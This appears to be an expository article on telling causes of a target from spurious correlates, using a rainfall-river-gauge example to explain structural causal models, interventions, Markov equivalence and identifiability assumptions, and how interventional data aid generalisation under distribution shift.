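# Telling the causes of a target from spurious correlates with interventional data, and what this does for generalisation under distribution shift

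## What separates a cause of the target from a variable that merely correlates with it?

A predictive model estimates a target from variables that correlate with it. Some of these variables help cause the target, while others result from it or share a cause with it. The difference hardly matters for prediction while conditions stay fixed, since the correlations persist in new data, but it can matter a great deal when a change in conditions destroys some correlations and leaves others intact. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell the causes of a target from its other correlates, mostly by using experiments or data from several settings.

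A common example, set out as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Such a network then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

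In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach scene, its top five labels mentioned water and shore but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal". A few photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also reports a much larger experiment with camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. A network trained on images from ten sites misclassified 19% of new images from those sites and 41% of images from sites it had not seen. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. However, lighting and camera type also differ between sites, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of scenery.

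Later models have the same weakness. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the CounterAnimal test set, on which CLIP models (a family that matches images with text) do decently on animals in their usual surroundings but significantly worse on animals in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass.

### A running example

Pixels are an awkward place to define terms. Three numbers will do instead:

```
X1 ← N1
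Y  ← X1 + NY
X2 ← Y + N2
```

Y is the target, and N1, NY and N2 are independent Gaussian noise terms with mean zero. The equations come from Arjovsky and colleagues, with every noise variance set to 1. For example, X1 could be rainfall, Y the height of a river and X2 the reading on an unreliable gauge, all measured as deviations from their averages.

The best guess of Y from X1 alone is X1 itself, with an average squared error of 1. The best guess from X2 alone is two thirds of X2, with an error of 2/3, so the effect (X2) predicts the target better than the cause (X1) does. The best guess from both is (X1 + X2)/2, with an error of 1/2. Similarly, someone who wants to know the height of a river checks the gauge, whose reading is an effect of the height, before the record of rain, which is a cause.

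A predictor's risk is its average error on a given distribution. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, picks the predictor with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. Here ERM picks the all-feature predictor (X1 + X2)/2 over the causal predictor X1, which uses only the target's causes.

### Causal models and interventions

The three equations form a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The arrows show the direction of causation. The second equation can be rearranged as X1 = Y − NY, but the height of the river does not cause rain. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) compares the equals sign in such models to the assignment symbol in a programming language, which works in only one direction.

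The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here X1 → Y → X2. A direct cause is called a parent, so X1 is the parent of Y and Y is the parent of X2. A variable's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on, so X1 and Y are both ancestors of X2, and X2 is a descendant of both. These relationships depend on which variables the model includes. If Y is left out, X1 becomes a parent of X2, because the model has no variable between them. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, prove that leaving out such an intermediate variable preserves the model's causal interpretation, as long as nobody intervenes on the missing variable and there is no hidden confounding.

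A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that affects both the target and an observed variable. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example. Motivated people are more likely than others to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. If nobody recorded motivation, it is a hidden confounder of enrolment and employment, and people who enrolled will tend to find work more often even if the programme taught them nothing.

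A lottery for places on the course would remove the problem. It is a do-intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen or random value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the equations, one replaces the line for that variable with the new value and leaves the other lines unchanged. Suppose someone jams the gauge, so that the third line becomes X2 ← 3. The river is unaffected and Y still averages zero, whereas in data without the intervention, the expected value of Y given X2 = 3 is 2. For X1, the expected value of Y is 3 whether one observes X1 = 3 or sets it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that open umbrellas suggest it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain.

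Many changes are milder than this. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) notes that an intervention need not break a variable's link to its original causes. A soft intervention changes how a variable is produced but keeps some or all of its causes. For example, replacing the gauge with a cruder one that raises the noise variance from 1 to 4 is a soft intervention on X2, because the reading still depends on the river.

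Researchers can also approximate a do-intervention with images. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) combines each of 33 kinds of object with every background on a fixed list that includes water, snow, forest and desert, so the background carries no information about the object.

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a year or an experimental condition, in which data follow one distribution. In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cow pictures show pasture and another where 90% do. Environments may come from a designed experiment, but *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) deals more with the common case where nobody controlled what changed between environments or knows exactly what it was.

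Out-of-distribution (OOD) error is a predictor's error on data from a distribution other than the training one. (Arjovsky and colleagues use "OOD risk" only for the worst such error over a class of environments.) If the gauge starts giving random readings with the same spread as before, the error of (X1 + X2)/2 rises from 1/2 to 2, while the error of X1 stays at 1.

### How a variable comes to correlate with the target

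In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that whenever two quantities are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or some third quantity causes both. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, illustrates this with storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates across European countries. Storks could bring babies, babies could attract storks, or economic development could cause both. These explanations cannot be distinguished using observations of storks and births alone.

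Reichenbach's principle leaves out another source of correlation, selection of the sample. Suppose a hospital admits only people with pneumonia or a broken leg, and that the two conditions are unrelated in the town's population. Any inpatient without a broken leg must then have pneumonia, so the two conditions correlate negatively in the hospital's records. In a causal graph, admission is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from both conditions, and holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. Arjovsky and colleagues also attribute the correlation between cows and grass to selection, because it depends on which photographs exist.

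Small samples also produce correlations by chance, but these disappear with more data. Correlations from the other routes persist however much data one collects, and the routes can combine. For example, if the training course does work, enrolment both causes employment and shares a hidden cause with it.

From here on, a spurious correlate is a variable that correlates with the target but does not cause it. This includes the target's effects, variables that share a cause with it, and variables correlated with it only because of how the data were selected. Indirect causes are not spurious, because they do affect the target. X2 is spurious by this definition, however well it predicts the target.

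Not everyone uses "spurious" this way. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the conventional statistical meaning as a non-causal relationship that arises from coincidence or confounding. This is narrower because it does not mention effects. Machine learning usage is looser. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it is not expected to hold in the future as it did in the past. In a first sample of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Most authors judged a correlation by practical criteria, such as whether it carried over to new data or whether a human would have used it.

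A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense without being spurious in the stability sense. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but Bell and Wang point out that it is probably stable and that a model could use the brightness to predict the tide fairly well. A correlation that varies from one environment to another is better called unstable, and whether a spurious correlate is also unstable depends on what changes between environments.

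### The principle of the unchanged mechanism

The case for preferring causes is that if the mechanism producing the target stays the same, so does the distribution of the target given all its parents, whatever interventions do to the other variables. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models, under both do-interventions and soft interventions. Interventions on other variables do not change the target's equation, and its noise term keeps the same distribution and remains independent of the parents. The distribution of the target given its parents is therefore unchanged.

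In the running example, Y given X1 = x is Gaussian with mean x and variance 1. This remains true if the rainfall becomes three times as variable or the gauge jams. The distribution of Y given both X1 and X2, however, depends on the gauge. With the original gauge, its mean is 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 and its variance is 0.5. With the cruder gauge, the mean is 0.8·X1 + 0.2·X2 and the variance is 0.8. The river behaves as before, but the distribution changes because the gauge readings are less informative.

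Borriero and colleagues write a version of the principle as an equation:

p(Y | do(parents = x)) = p(Y | parents = x)

Y has the same distribution whether we set its parents to some values or observe them at those values. This fails for X2, where the expected value of Y was 2 when we observed a reading of 3 and 0 when we forced a reading of 3.

The principle requires conditioning on all of the target's direct causes. Suppose snowmelt also feeds the river and the model omits it. After a warm spring, the river stands higher for any given rainfall, so the distribution of Y given X1 alone changes. Replacing a direct cause with an indirect one can fail in a similar way. Cloud cover predicts the river's height only while a given amount of cloud brings the usual amount of rain. If engineers dredge the riverbed, they change the target's own mechanism, and the principle no longer applies. Hidden confounders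 are also a problem, because they make the target's noise depend on its parents.

Some methods use the principle as a test. If the target's mechanism is the same across environments but the target's distribution given some set of variables differs, that set cannot be the target's full set of parents.

Economists were using this idea in the 1930s and 1940s, long before it was used in machine learning. They called it autonomy, a term Trygve Haavelmo took from Ragnar Frisch. In Haavelmo's example, one can measure very accurately how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the throttle position, but that relationship may break down as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics that govern the parts still hold. Haavelmo considered a relation more autonomous the wider the range of changes under which it would hold.

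Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo's 1943 paper with making the idea usable by representing a policy as a change to one equation that keeps all the others. In 1960, Strotz and Wold went further and removed the equation altogether, an operation that became Pearl's do-operator. Recent authors tend to cite a 1989 paper by Aldrich for autonomy, and Pearl's work for the same property, which they then call modularity.

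The assumption that intervening on one variable leaves the equations for the others unchanged can be false. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Modularity*, sees no reason why the laws of a system must satisfy it. Wang and colleagues give a medical example in which administering a treatment may change how patients behave or how the outcome is measured, so that the equation for the outcome no longer holds. Pearl replies to such objections that whoever poses the question should specify the intervention together with its side effects, as a change to several parts of the model at once. That seems right as a defence of the formalism, but it helps less in practice because someone still has to know what the side effects are. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) takes the more modest position that a relation is only ever invariant with respect to a particular set of changes, so a claim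 of invariance has to specify which changes it covers.

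## Why can observational data not tell causes from other correlates?

Suppose that X and Y each have mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is 0.5, and that their joint distribution is Gaussian. At least three causal models produce exactly this distribution:

| Model | Equations | Noise variances |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X ← N1, Y ← 0.5·X + N2 | 1, 0.75 |
| Y causes X | Y ← N1, X ← 0.5·Y + N2 | 1, 0.75 |
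| A hidden variable H causes both | H ← N0, X ← √0.5·H + N1, Y ← √0.5·H + N2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |

If X causes Y, the variance of Y is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and the covariance is 0.5. If H causes both, X and Y each have variance 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and their covariance is √0.5 · √0.5 = 0.5. Means, variances and covariances fully determine a joint Gaussian distribution, so no statistic computed from observations of X and Y can distinguish the models. The models differ only under intervention. Setting X to 2 raises the expected value of Y to 1 if X causes Y, and leaves it at 0 otherwise.

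Combinations of these models also fit the data. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, points out that a change in Gaussian confounding can offset a change in the direct effect, leaving the observed distribution the same. For example, X could lower Y, with a coefficient of −0.2, while a hidden confounder adds 0.7 to their covariance. The correlation would still be 0.5, so the data don't determine even the sign of the effect.

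### The tie in the running example

In the running example, X1 (rainfall) causes Y (the river's height), which causes X2 (the gauge reading), and every noise term has variance 1. Here is a model with both arrows reversed:

```
X2 ← M2                  M2 has variance 3
Y  ← (2/3)·X2 + MY       MY has variance 2/3
X1 ← (1/2)·Y + M1        M1 has variance 1/2
```

Both models give X1, Y and X2 variances of 1, 2 and 3, with covariances of 1 between X1 and Y, 2 between Y and X2, and 1 between X1 and X2. Yet the parent of Y is X1 in the original model and X2 in the reversed one. A third model, in which Y has no parents and causes both X1 and X2, gives the same variances and covariances. In this model, Y has variance 2, X1 is Y/2 plus noise of variance 1/2, and X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. The knowledge that gauges do not raise rivers comes from outside the data.

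A larger sample would not distinguish the three models, because it would only improve the estimates of the variances and covariances, which are the same in all three. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues by contradiction that in general no rule can work out the effects of interventions from the observational distribution alone, because it would have to return different answers for the same input. For the same reason, a more expressive neural network does not help.

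The problem extends beyond Gaussian variables. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates. The theorem shows that almost every structural causal model shares its observational distribution with another model that gives different results under intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with n variables in which the information missing from even infinite observational data grows in proportion to n².

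Testing for invariance does not help either if all the data come from one environment. Peters and colleagues note in their paper on invariant prediction that every set of variables then passes the test if the data are Gaussian. In the running example, one can write Y as a linear function of X1, X2 or both, plus noise that is independent of the chosen variables.

### Why accuracy is no guide

The best guess of Y from a single Gaussian variable has an average squared error of Var(Y)·(1 − r²), where r is that variable's correlation with Y. In the running example, where the gauge's noise has variance 1, the effect correlates with Y more strongly than the cause does and so predicts it better. A noisy enough gauge reverses the order:

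| Variance of the gauge's noise | Error from X1 (cause) | Error from X2 (effect) | Error from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/3 | 4/5 |

The reversed model has the same errors as the original, but in it X2 is the cause. Since the data are identical under both models, choosing the better single predictor would mean picking X2 either way, which is the effect if the original model is true and the cause if the reversed model is true.

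Ordinary training, then, has no reason to prefer causes. With enough data, it tends towards the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children (direct effects) and the children's other parents. Given the values of these variables, no other variable adds any information about the target. (Strictly, the smallest set with this property is the Markov boundary, but many authors use the looser name.)

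*Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with lung cancer. In the example, smoking and genetics are its parents, and coughing and fatigue are its children. Allergy also belongs to the Markov blanket because it causes coughing, and a cough is weaker evidence of cancer in a patient with an allergy. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer well on their own, but if they result only from smoking, they add nothing to the prediction once we know who smokes.

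Another parent of the target's child can reduce the prediction error even if it doesn't help predict the target on its own. Suppose heat distorts the gauge, so that X2 ← Y + T + N2, where the temperature T has variance 1 and is unrelated to the river. Without T, the noise in the gauge reading has variance 2, and the error from using X1 and X2 together is 2/3. With T, we can correct the reading, and the error falls back to 1/2.

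*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, predicting from the Markov blanket achieves the lowest possible squared error, and that any other set of variables that does so must contain the blanket. *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (2026) shows that every variable outside the blanket has a coefficient of zero in the best linear predictor. A finite sample never gives exact zeros, but *Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020) argues that some common feature selection methods, including sparse regression, amount to an approximate search for the blanket.

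An experiment by Wan and colleagues fits this view. On 3,450 synthetic prediction tasks, they compared models trained on all variables with models trained only on the true blanket. Using only the blanket cut the median error by 35% for ridge regression, which keeps every variable. The reduction was only 2% for the lasso, which drops variables, and 4% for XGBoost, which builds decision trees from variables that help prediction. The lasso and XGBoost had presumably already discarded most variables outside the blanket, though Wan and colleagues warn that such methods select by correlation and can also drop variables that matter.

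Even if we knew the blanket exactly, we could not tell which of its variables are causes. In the running example, the blanket of Y is X1 and X2 whether both arrows point forwards, both point backwards or both start at Y.

### What conditional independence reveals

Observational data do carry some causal information. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any information about the other. Rainfall and the gauge reading are correlated, but they are independent given the river's height, because rain affects the gauge only through the river.

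A causal graph implies a set of such independences, and two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same set. Verma and Pearl showed around 1990 that this happens exactly when the graphs have the same adjacencies (pairs of variables joined by an arrow in either direction) and the same colliders whose two parents are not adjacent to each other.

The graphs X1 → Y → X2, X1 ← Y ← X2 and X1 ← Y → X2 are Markov equivalent because they have the same adjacencies and no colliders. The remaining orientation, X1 → Y ← X2, makes Y a collider and implies that X1 and X2 are independent. Their correlation is about 0.58, so the data rule this graph out. If the model is linear Gaussian, the data cannot distinguish the other three. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) explain in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* that two linear Gaussian graphs can generate the same distributions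 if and only if they are Markov equivalent.

The number of graphs that observational data cannot tell apart varies a great deal. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) cites earlier work that found an average of fewer than four equivalent graphs when every graph on a small number of variables is equally likely. But most such graphs are dense, and Jahn and colleagues expect real causal structures to be sparse. They prove that for sparse random graphs, the number of equivalent graphs grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables. If hidden confounders are possible, even the adjacencies are no longer certain.

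### A collider that settles the direction

Now give the river a second cause, snowmelt (X3), which is independent of rainfall and also has variance 1:

```
Y ← X1 + X3 + NY
```

Rainfall (X1) and snowmelt (X3) are uncorrelated overall, but among days when the river height (Y) is the same, more rain goes with less snowmelt. Y has variance 3 and a covariance of 1 with each cause, so the covariance of X1 and X3 given Y is 0 − (1·1)/3 = −1/3, a correlation of −1/2. If Y were instead a link in a chain between X1 and X3, or their common cause, X1 and X3 would be correlated overall and independent given Y. Only a collider fits the observed pattern, so both arrows must point into Y.

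This also settles the direction of the arrow between Y and the gauge reading, X2. If X2 caused Y, then Y would be a collider between X1 and X2, and rainfall would be independent of the gauge reading. It is not, so the arrow runs from Y to X2. One extra cause was enough to determine this direction without any intervention. The PC algorithm, a classic method of causal discovery, automates this reasoning. It tests conditional independences to find the adjacencies, looks for colliders, and then works out which other arrow directions follow.

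The example assumes no hidden confounders. If there might be some, the collider shows only that Y does not cause X1 or X3, because either could share a hidden cause with Y instead of causing it.

The reasoning also needs an assumption called faithfulness, which is that the data contain no independences except those that the graph implies. The original running example, without snowmelt, shows what this excludes. Its joint distribution also arises from the following model, in which both X1 and X2 are parents of Y:

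```
X1 ← K1                      K1 has variance 1
X2 ← X1 + K2                 K2 has variance 2
Y  ← (X1 + X2)/2 + KY        KY has variance 1/2
```

In this graph X1 and X2 are adjacent, so its structure does not make them independent given Y. They are independent given Y only because the direct link between them exactly cancels the association created by holding Y fixed. The faithfulness assumption excludes such models because exact cancellation would be too much of a coincidence.

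This coincidence sometimes occurs in practice. Suppose dam operators release less water when it rains. The release is R ← −X1 + NR and the river's height is Y ← X1 + R + NY, where X1 is rainfall. Rain raises the river directly and lowers it by the same amount through the dam. This cancellation is quite plausible, since dam operators often try to keep the water level steady. Rainfall and height are then independent, although rainfall is a parent of height, and both correlate with the release. The PC algorithm would take R for a collider and conclude that the height of the river causes the release and that rain does not affect the river. The equations follow an example in the 2013 paper by Peters and colleagues.

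Faithfulness can also fail without fine-tuned coefficients. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses exclusive-or relations, such as a lamp that is on exactly when two switches are in different positions. If the switches are independent and each is equally likely to be up or down, the lamp is independent of each switch alone but depends on both together.

If the coefficients of a linear model are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, exact cancellation has probability zero. Near-cancellation matters more in practice, because a finite sample cannot distinguish a tiny correlation from none. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, simulated sparse linear models with ten variables and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In about 90% of them, at least one nonzero conditional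 correlation was smaller than 0.01. Sampling error shrinks to that size at roughly 10,000 observations. The PC algorithm does not rely on all of these correlations, but counting only those between adjacent variables, with limited conditioning sets, reduced the proportion only slightly.

### Breaking the tie by assumption

A distribution contains more information than its conditional independences. If we restrict the form of the equations or the noise, this additional information can reveal the direction of a causal arrow.

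**Non-Gaussian noise.** In 2006 Shimizu and colleagues introduced LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. It assumes linear equations, no feedback loops, no hidden confounders, and independent, non-Gaussian noise terms. For example, let Y ← X1 + NY, where X1 and NY are both uniform between −1 and 1. Given any value of X1, Y can lie anywhere in an interval of width 2. But the range of X1 given Y depends on the value of Y. If Y is 0, X1 could be anywhere from −1 to 1, but if Y is 1.9, X1 must lie between 0.9 and 1. So X1 is not a multiple of Y plus independent noise, even though the residual X1 − Y/2 is uncorrelated with Y.

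The general argument relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Regressing the cause on the effect leaves a residual that contains both noise terms, and so does the effect. By the theorem, two such sums can be independent only if the terms they share are Gaussian. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) gives this as the reason the direction is identifiable. A method has to test for independence because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions.

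With Gaussian noise, the asymmetry disappears and both causal directions again fit the data equally well. Ni also notes that nearly Gaussian noise gives little information about direction in a finite sample, and that hidden common causes and measurement error add noise terms that the basic argument does not allow for.

**Nonlinear equations with additive noise.** This model assumes that Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X. The noise may be Gaussian if f is nonlinear. Suppose Y is X² plus a little noise. When Y is near 4, X is near 2 or −2, and when Y is near 0, so is X. X therefore cannot be written as a function of Y plus noise independent of Y. In their 2013 paper, Peters and colleagues show that if X and N are both Gaussian, the causal direction is undetermined only when f is linear. The running example is this linear Gaussian case, which is an exception among additive-noise models.

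The test depends on the noise being additive, or close to it. Ni notes that if Y may be any function of X and an independent noise term, a model in either direction can reproduce the same joint distribution. If floods are more erratic in wet years, the size of the river's residual depends on rainfall, and the test may reject the true direction. A poor estimate of f can have the same effect. Researchers have extended the test to noise whose size varies with the cause, but each extension requires another assumption about the form of the equation.

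Results on real data have been modest. Mooij and Peters (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, tested several methods on 100 real pairs of variables for which they could argue which was the cause. The additive-noise method, which was among the best, got 63% (±10 points) of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, prove that the graph of even a linear Gaussian model can be identified from observational data if there are no hidden confounders and all the noise terms have the same variance. The original model in the running example meets both conditions, with all three noise variances equal to 1. The reversed model needs variances of 3, 2/3 and 1/2, and the model with Y as the common cause needs 2, 1/2 and 1. Someone who knew the variances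 were equal could therefore pick out the original.

This assumption depends on the units of measurement. If we multiply X1 by √2 and Y by √1.5, and divide X2 by √3, the reversed model becomes the one with noise variances of exactly 1, and the same method leads us to conclude that the gauge drives the river and the river drives the rain. Changing from millimetres to inches does not change what causes what, so to use the method we need an independent reason to think that the scales are comparable.

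This weakness has also distorted benchmarks. In simulated data, variance tends to increase from causes to effects, as it does from 1 to 2 to 3 in the running example. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) introduced a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. On common simulated benchmarks, it matched the leading algorithms of the time that search for graphs by continuous optimisation. When every variable was rescaled to variance 1, those algorithms could no longer recover the true graph or even its Markov equivalence class.

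## What do interventions reveal, and how many are needed?

In the running example, rainfall (X1) raises the river (Y), which moves the gauge reading (X2), but two other models fit the observations equally well. In all three, Y averages 1 on days when X1 = 1, and 2 on days when X2 = 3. The models disagree about what happens if someone sets X1 or X2 to those values, which we write as do(X1 = 1) and do(X2 = 3):

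| Model | Mean of Y after do(X1 = 1) | Mean of Y after do(X2 = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original (X1 → Y → X2) | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed (X1 ← Y ← X2) | 0 | 2 |
| Y causes both (X1 ← Y → X2) | 0 | 0 |

Jamming the gauge at 3 does not affect the river in the original model. In the reversed model, Y is (2/3)·X2 plus noise, so Y's mean rises to 2. Y's standard deviation stays below 1.5 in all these experiments, so a few dozen measurements under each intervention would distinguish the three models.

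Interventions also separate the two-variable models from the previous section, in which X and Y have a correlation of 0.5:

| Model | Mean of Y after setting X to 2 | Mean of X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0 | 1 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0 | 0 |

An experiment on X alone cannot show whether X is an effect of Y or shares a hidden cause with Y. Someone looking only for the causes of Y does not need another experiment to settle this, because X is a spurious correlate either way.

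Causation and confounding can also occur together. In one model from the previous section, X lowers Y with a coefficient of −0.2 while a hidden confounder keeps their correlation at 0.5. Y then has a mean of 1 when we observe X = 2, but a mean of −0.4 when we set X to 2. The experiment gives the correct sign because the experimenter chooses X independently of the confounder. Ronald Fisher's case for randomised experiments in the 1930s rested on the same point.

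### Direct and indirect causes

If Y responds when we set a variable, that variable is an ancestor of Y, but it may not be a parent. Suppose we add cloud cover (C) to the model:

```
C  ← NC          NC has variance 1/2
X1 ← C + NX      NX has variance 1/2
Y  ← X1 + NY     NY has variance 1
```

Setting C to 2 raises the mean of Y to 2, although clouds affect the river only through rain. To test whether C is a parent, we also have to hold the rainfall, X1, fixed. If we set X1 to 0, the mean of Y is 0 whatever we do to C. If we hold C fixed instead, raising X1 by 1 still raises Y by 1, so X1 is a parent.

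The philosopher James Woodward uses this test to define a direct cause. As Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* presents the definition, x is a direct cause of z, relative to a set of variables, if a possible intervention on x changes z while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed at some values. One combination of values is enough. A full petrol tank makes no difference to whether a car starts if the battery is dead, but it is still a direct cause because it makes a difference when the battery is charged. An experimenter may therefore have to try several settings of the other variables before ruling a cause out.

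Holding everything else fixed is often impractical, so researchers may randomise one variable and adjust for the others statistically. In the cloud example this works: if we randomise C and regress Y on C and X1, the coefficient of C is zero. However, it can fail if there is a hidden confounder. Suppose storms (H) bring rain and also push seawater up the river mouth:

```
X1 ← C + H + NX
Y  ← X1 + H + NY
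```

If H and NX have equal variances, the regression gives C a coefficient of −1/2, as if clouds lowered the river directly. This happens because heavy rain on a day with little cloud suggests a storm, which raises the river by more than the rain alone would. Setting the rainfall by intervention cuts the link between rain and storms, so the regression then gives C the correct coefficient of zero.

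Adjusting for an effect of Y is also a mistake. If heat makes the gauge read too high, then among days with the same reading, the river is lower on the hotter ones. Adjusting for the reading would therefore make temperature look like a cause of Y, even in an experiment that randomised temperature.

We also can't conclude that a variable is not a cause just because intervening on it produces no response. In the earlier example where dam operators release less water when it rains, do(X1 = 1) leaves the mean of Y at zero because the operators offset the rain exactly. We see the direct effect only if we also hold the release fixed.

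With hidden variables, even Woodward's test can miss a direct cause. Eberhardt constructs two models of three observed binary variables, x, y and z, with two hidden confounders. In one model x affects z only through y, and in the other it also affects z directly, yet every experiment on the observed variables gives the same results in both. Where the direct effect operates, it lowers the probability of z by 0.15 if a hidden variable v is 1 and raises it by 0.10 if v is 0. Since v is 1 with probability 0.4, the two effects cancel on average. Such cancellation requires an exact numerical coincidence, so it is more of a problem for the definition than for practice.

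### Soft interventions and unknown targets

A do-intervention removes confounding, but it also hides the causes of the variable it sets. Once someone has jammed a river gauge, its readings carry no information about whether the river normally drives it. A soft intervention changes a variable while leaving its usual causes in place. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of income. Assigning incomes at random would be enormously expensive, and unethical if some people got too little to live on. Researchers could instead add $10,000 a year to what people already earn, and income would still depend on education and family background.

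In the running example, this kind of shift is as informative as a do-intervention. Adding 1 to the rainfall every day raises the mean of Y by 1 in the original model and doesn't change it in the reversed one. Adding 3 to the gauge reading doesn't change the mean of Y in the original model and raises it by 2 in the reversed one. These changes are the same as those in the table of do-interventions.

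Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018), in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*, prove that soft interventions rule out exactly the same graphs as do-interventions on the same variables, provided that observational data are also available and there are no hidden confounders. This is useful in genetics, where an attempt to delete a gene may fail in some cells. Without observational data, this equivalence no longer holds. With only one experiment on each of two linked variables, do-interventions reveal the direction of the arrow between them, but soft interventions may not.

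Soft interventions do not remove confounding. This is sometimes harmless, because one can test whether Y responds to the intervention itself, such as a randomly assigned $10,000, rather than to total income. But Eberhardt and Scheines also found two graphs of three variables, with a hidden confounder for each pair, that differ by one arrow and imply the same conditional independences even under soft interventions on all three variables.

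Sometimes we don't know exactly which variables an intervention changed. CRISPR gene editing, for example, can cut the genome in unintended places. Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, infer the targets from the data. They count a variable as a target if its distribution changes no matter which other variables we condition on. If someone replaces the gauge with a cruder one, X1 and Y keep their distributions, but X2's changes whether we condition on X1, Y, both or neither, so X2 must be the target.

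If every true target shows up in this way, the data narrow down the graph as far with unknown targets as with known ones. Squires and colleagues also show how this condition can fail. Suppose an intervention on the river halves the effect of rain and raises the variance of Y's noise from 1 to 1.75. The variance of Y is then 0.25 + 1.75 = 2, the same as before, so Y on its own looks unchanged. With data on X1 and Y only, a model in which Y causes X1 and the intervention acted on X1 fits just as well.

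### How each experiment narrows the set of graphs

Observational data can at best narrow the graph down to a Markov equivalence class. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, extend this idea to experiments. Two graphs are interventionally equivalent if, for every do-intervention performed, deleting the arrows into the variables it sets leaves two Markov equivalent graphs. If the original graphs are Markov equivalent, it is enough to check that each deletion leaves the same pairs of variables adjacent in both.

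The three graphs of the running example are in one observational class. Each experiment splits it differently:

| Experiment | X1 → Y → X2 | X1 ← Y ← X2 | X1 ← Y → X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X1 | Keeps both arrows | Loses the X1–Y arrow | Loses the X1–Y arrow |
| Set X2 | Loses the Y–X2 arrow | Keeps both arrows | Loses the Y–X2 arrow |
| Set Y | Keeps only Y → X2 | Keeps only Y → X1 | Keeps both arrows |

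Setting X1 identifies the original model if that model is true, but otherwise leaves two possible graphs. Setting the target, Y, always identifies the graph, because it shows which of Y's neighbours respond. But the target is often the one variable that researchers can't set, for example when it is a disease.

Hauser and Bühlmann assume that every variable varies naturally in at least one experiment. Suppose instead that every experiment randomises X. If Y does not respond, either the two variables are unrelated or Y causes X, and the data cannot distinguish the two cases. Observational data satisfy this assumption for all variables at once.

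One experiment can also determine arrows far from the variable it sets. Suppose 100 variables form a line, each adjacent only to its immediate neighbours, and observational data have ruled out colliders. All the arrows then lead away from a single source, which could be any of the 100 variables, so 100 graphs are possible. If we set a variable near the middle and only the right-hand of its two neighbours changes, the source is somewhere to the left, and every arrow to the right of the variable we set points right. Repeating this on the remaining stretch finds the source in at most six experiments.

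### How many experiments are needed?

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to find the whole causal graph of N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N > 2, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, about log2(N) + 1 are enough. For 1,000 variables, this means 10 experiments instead of 999.

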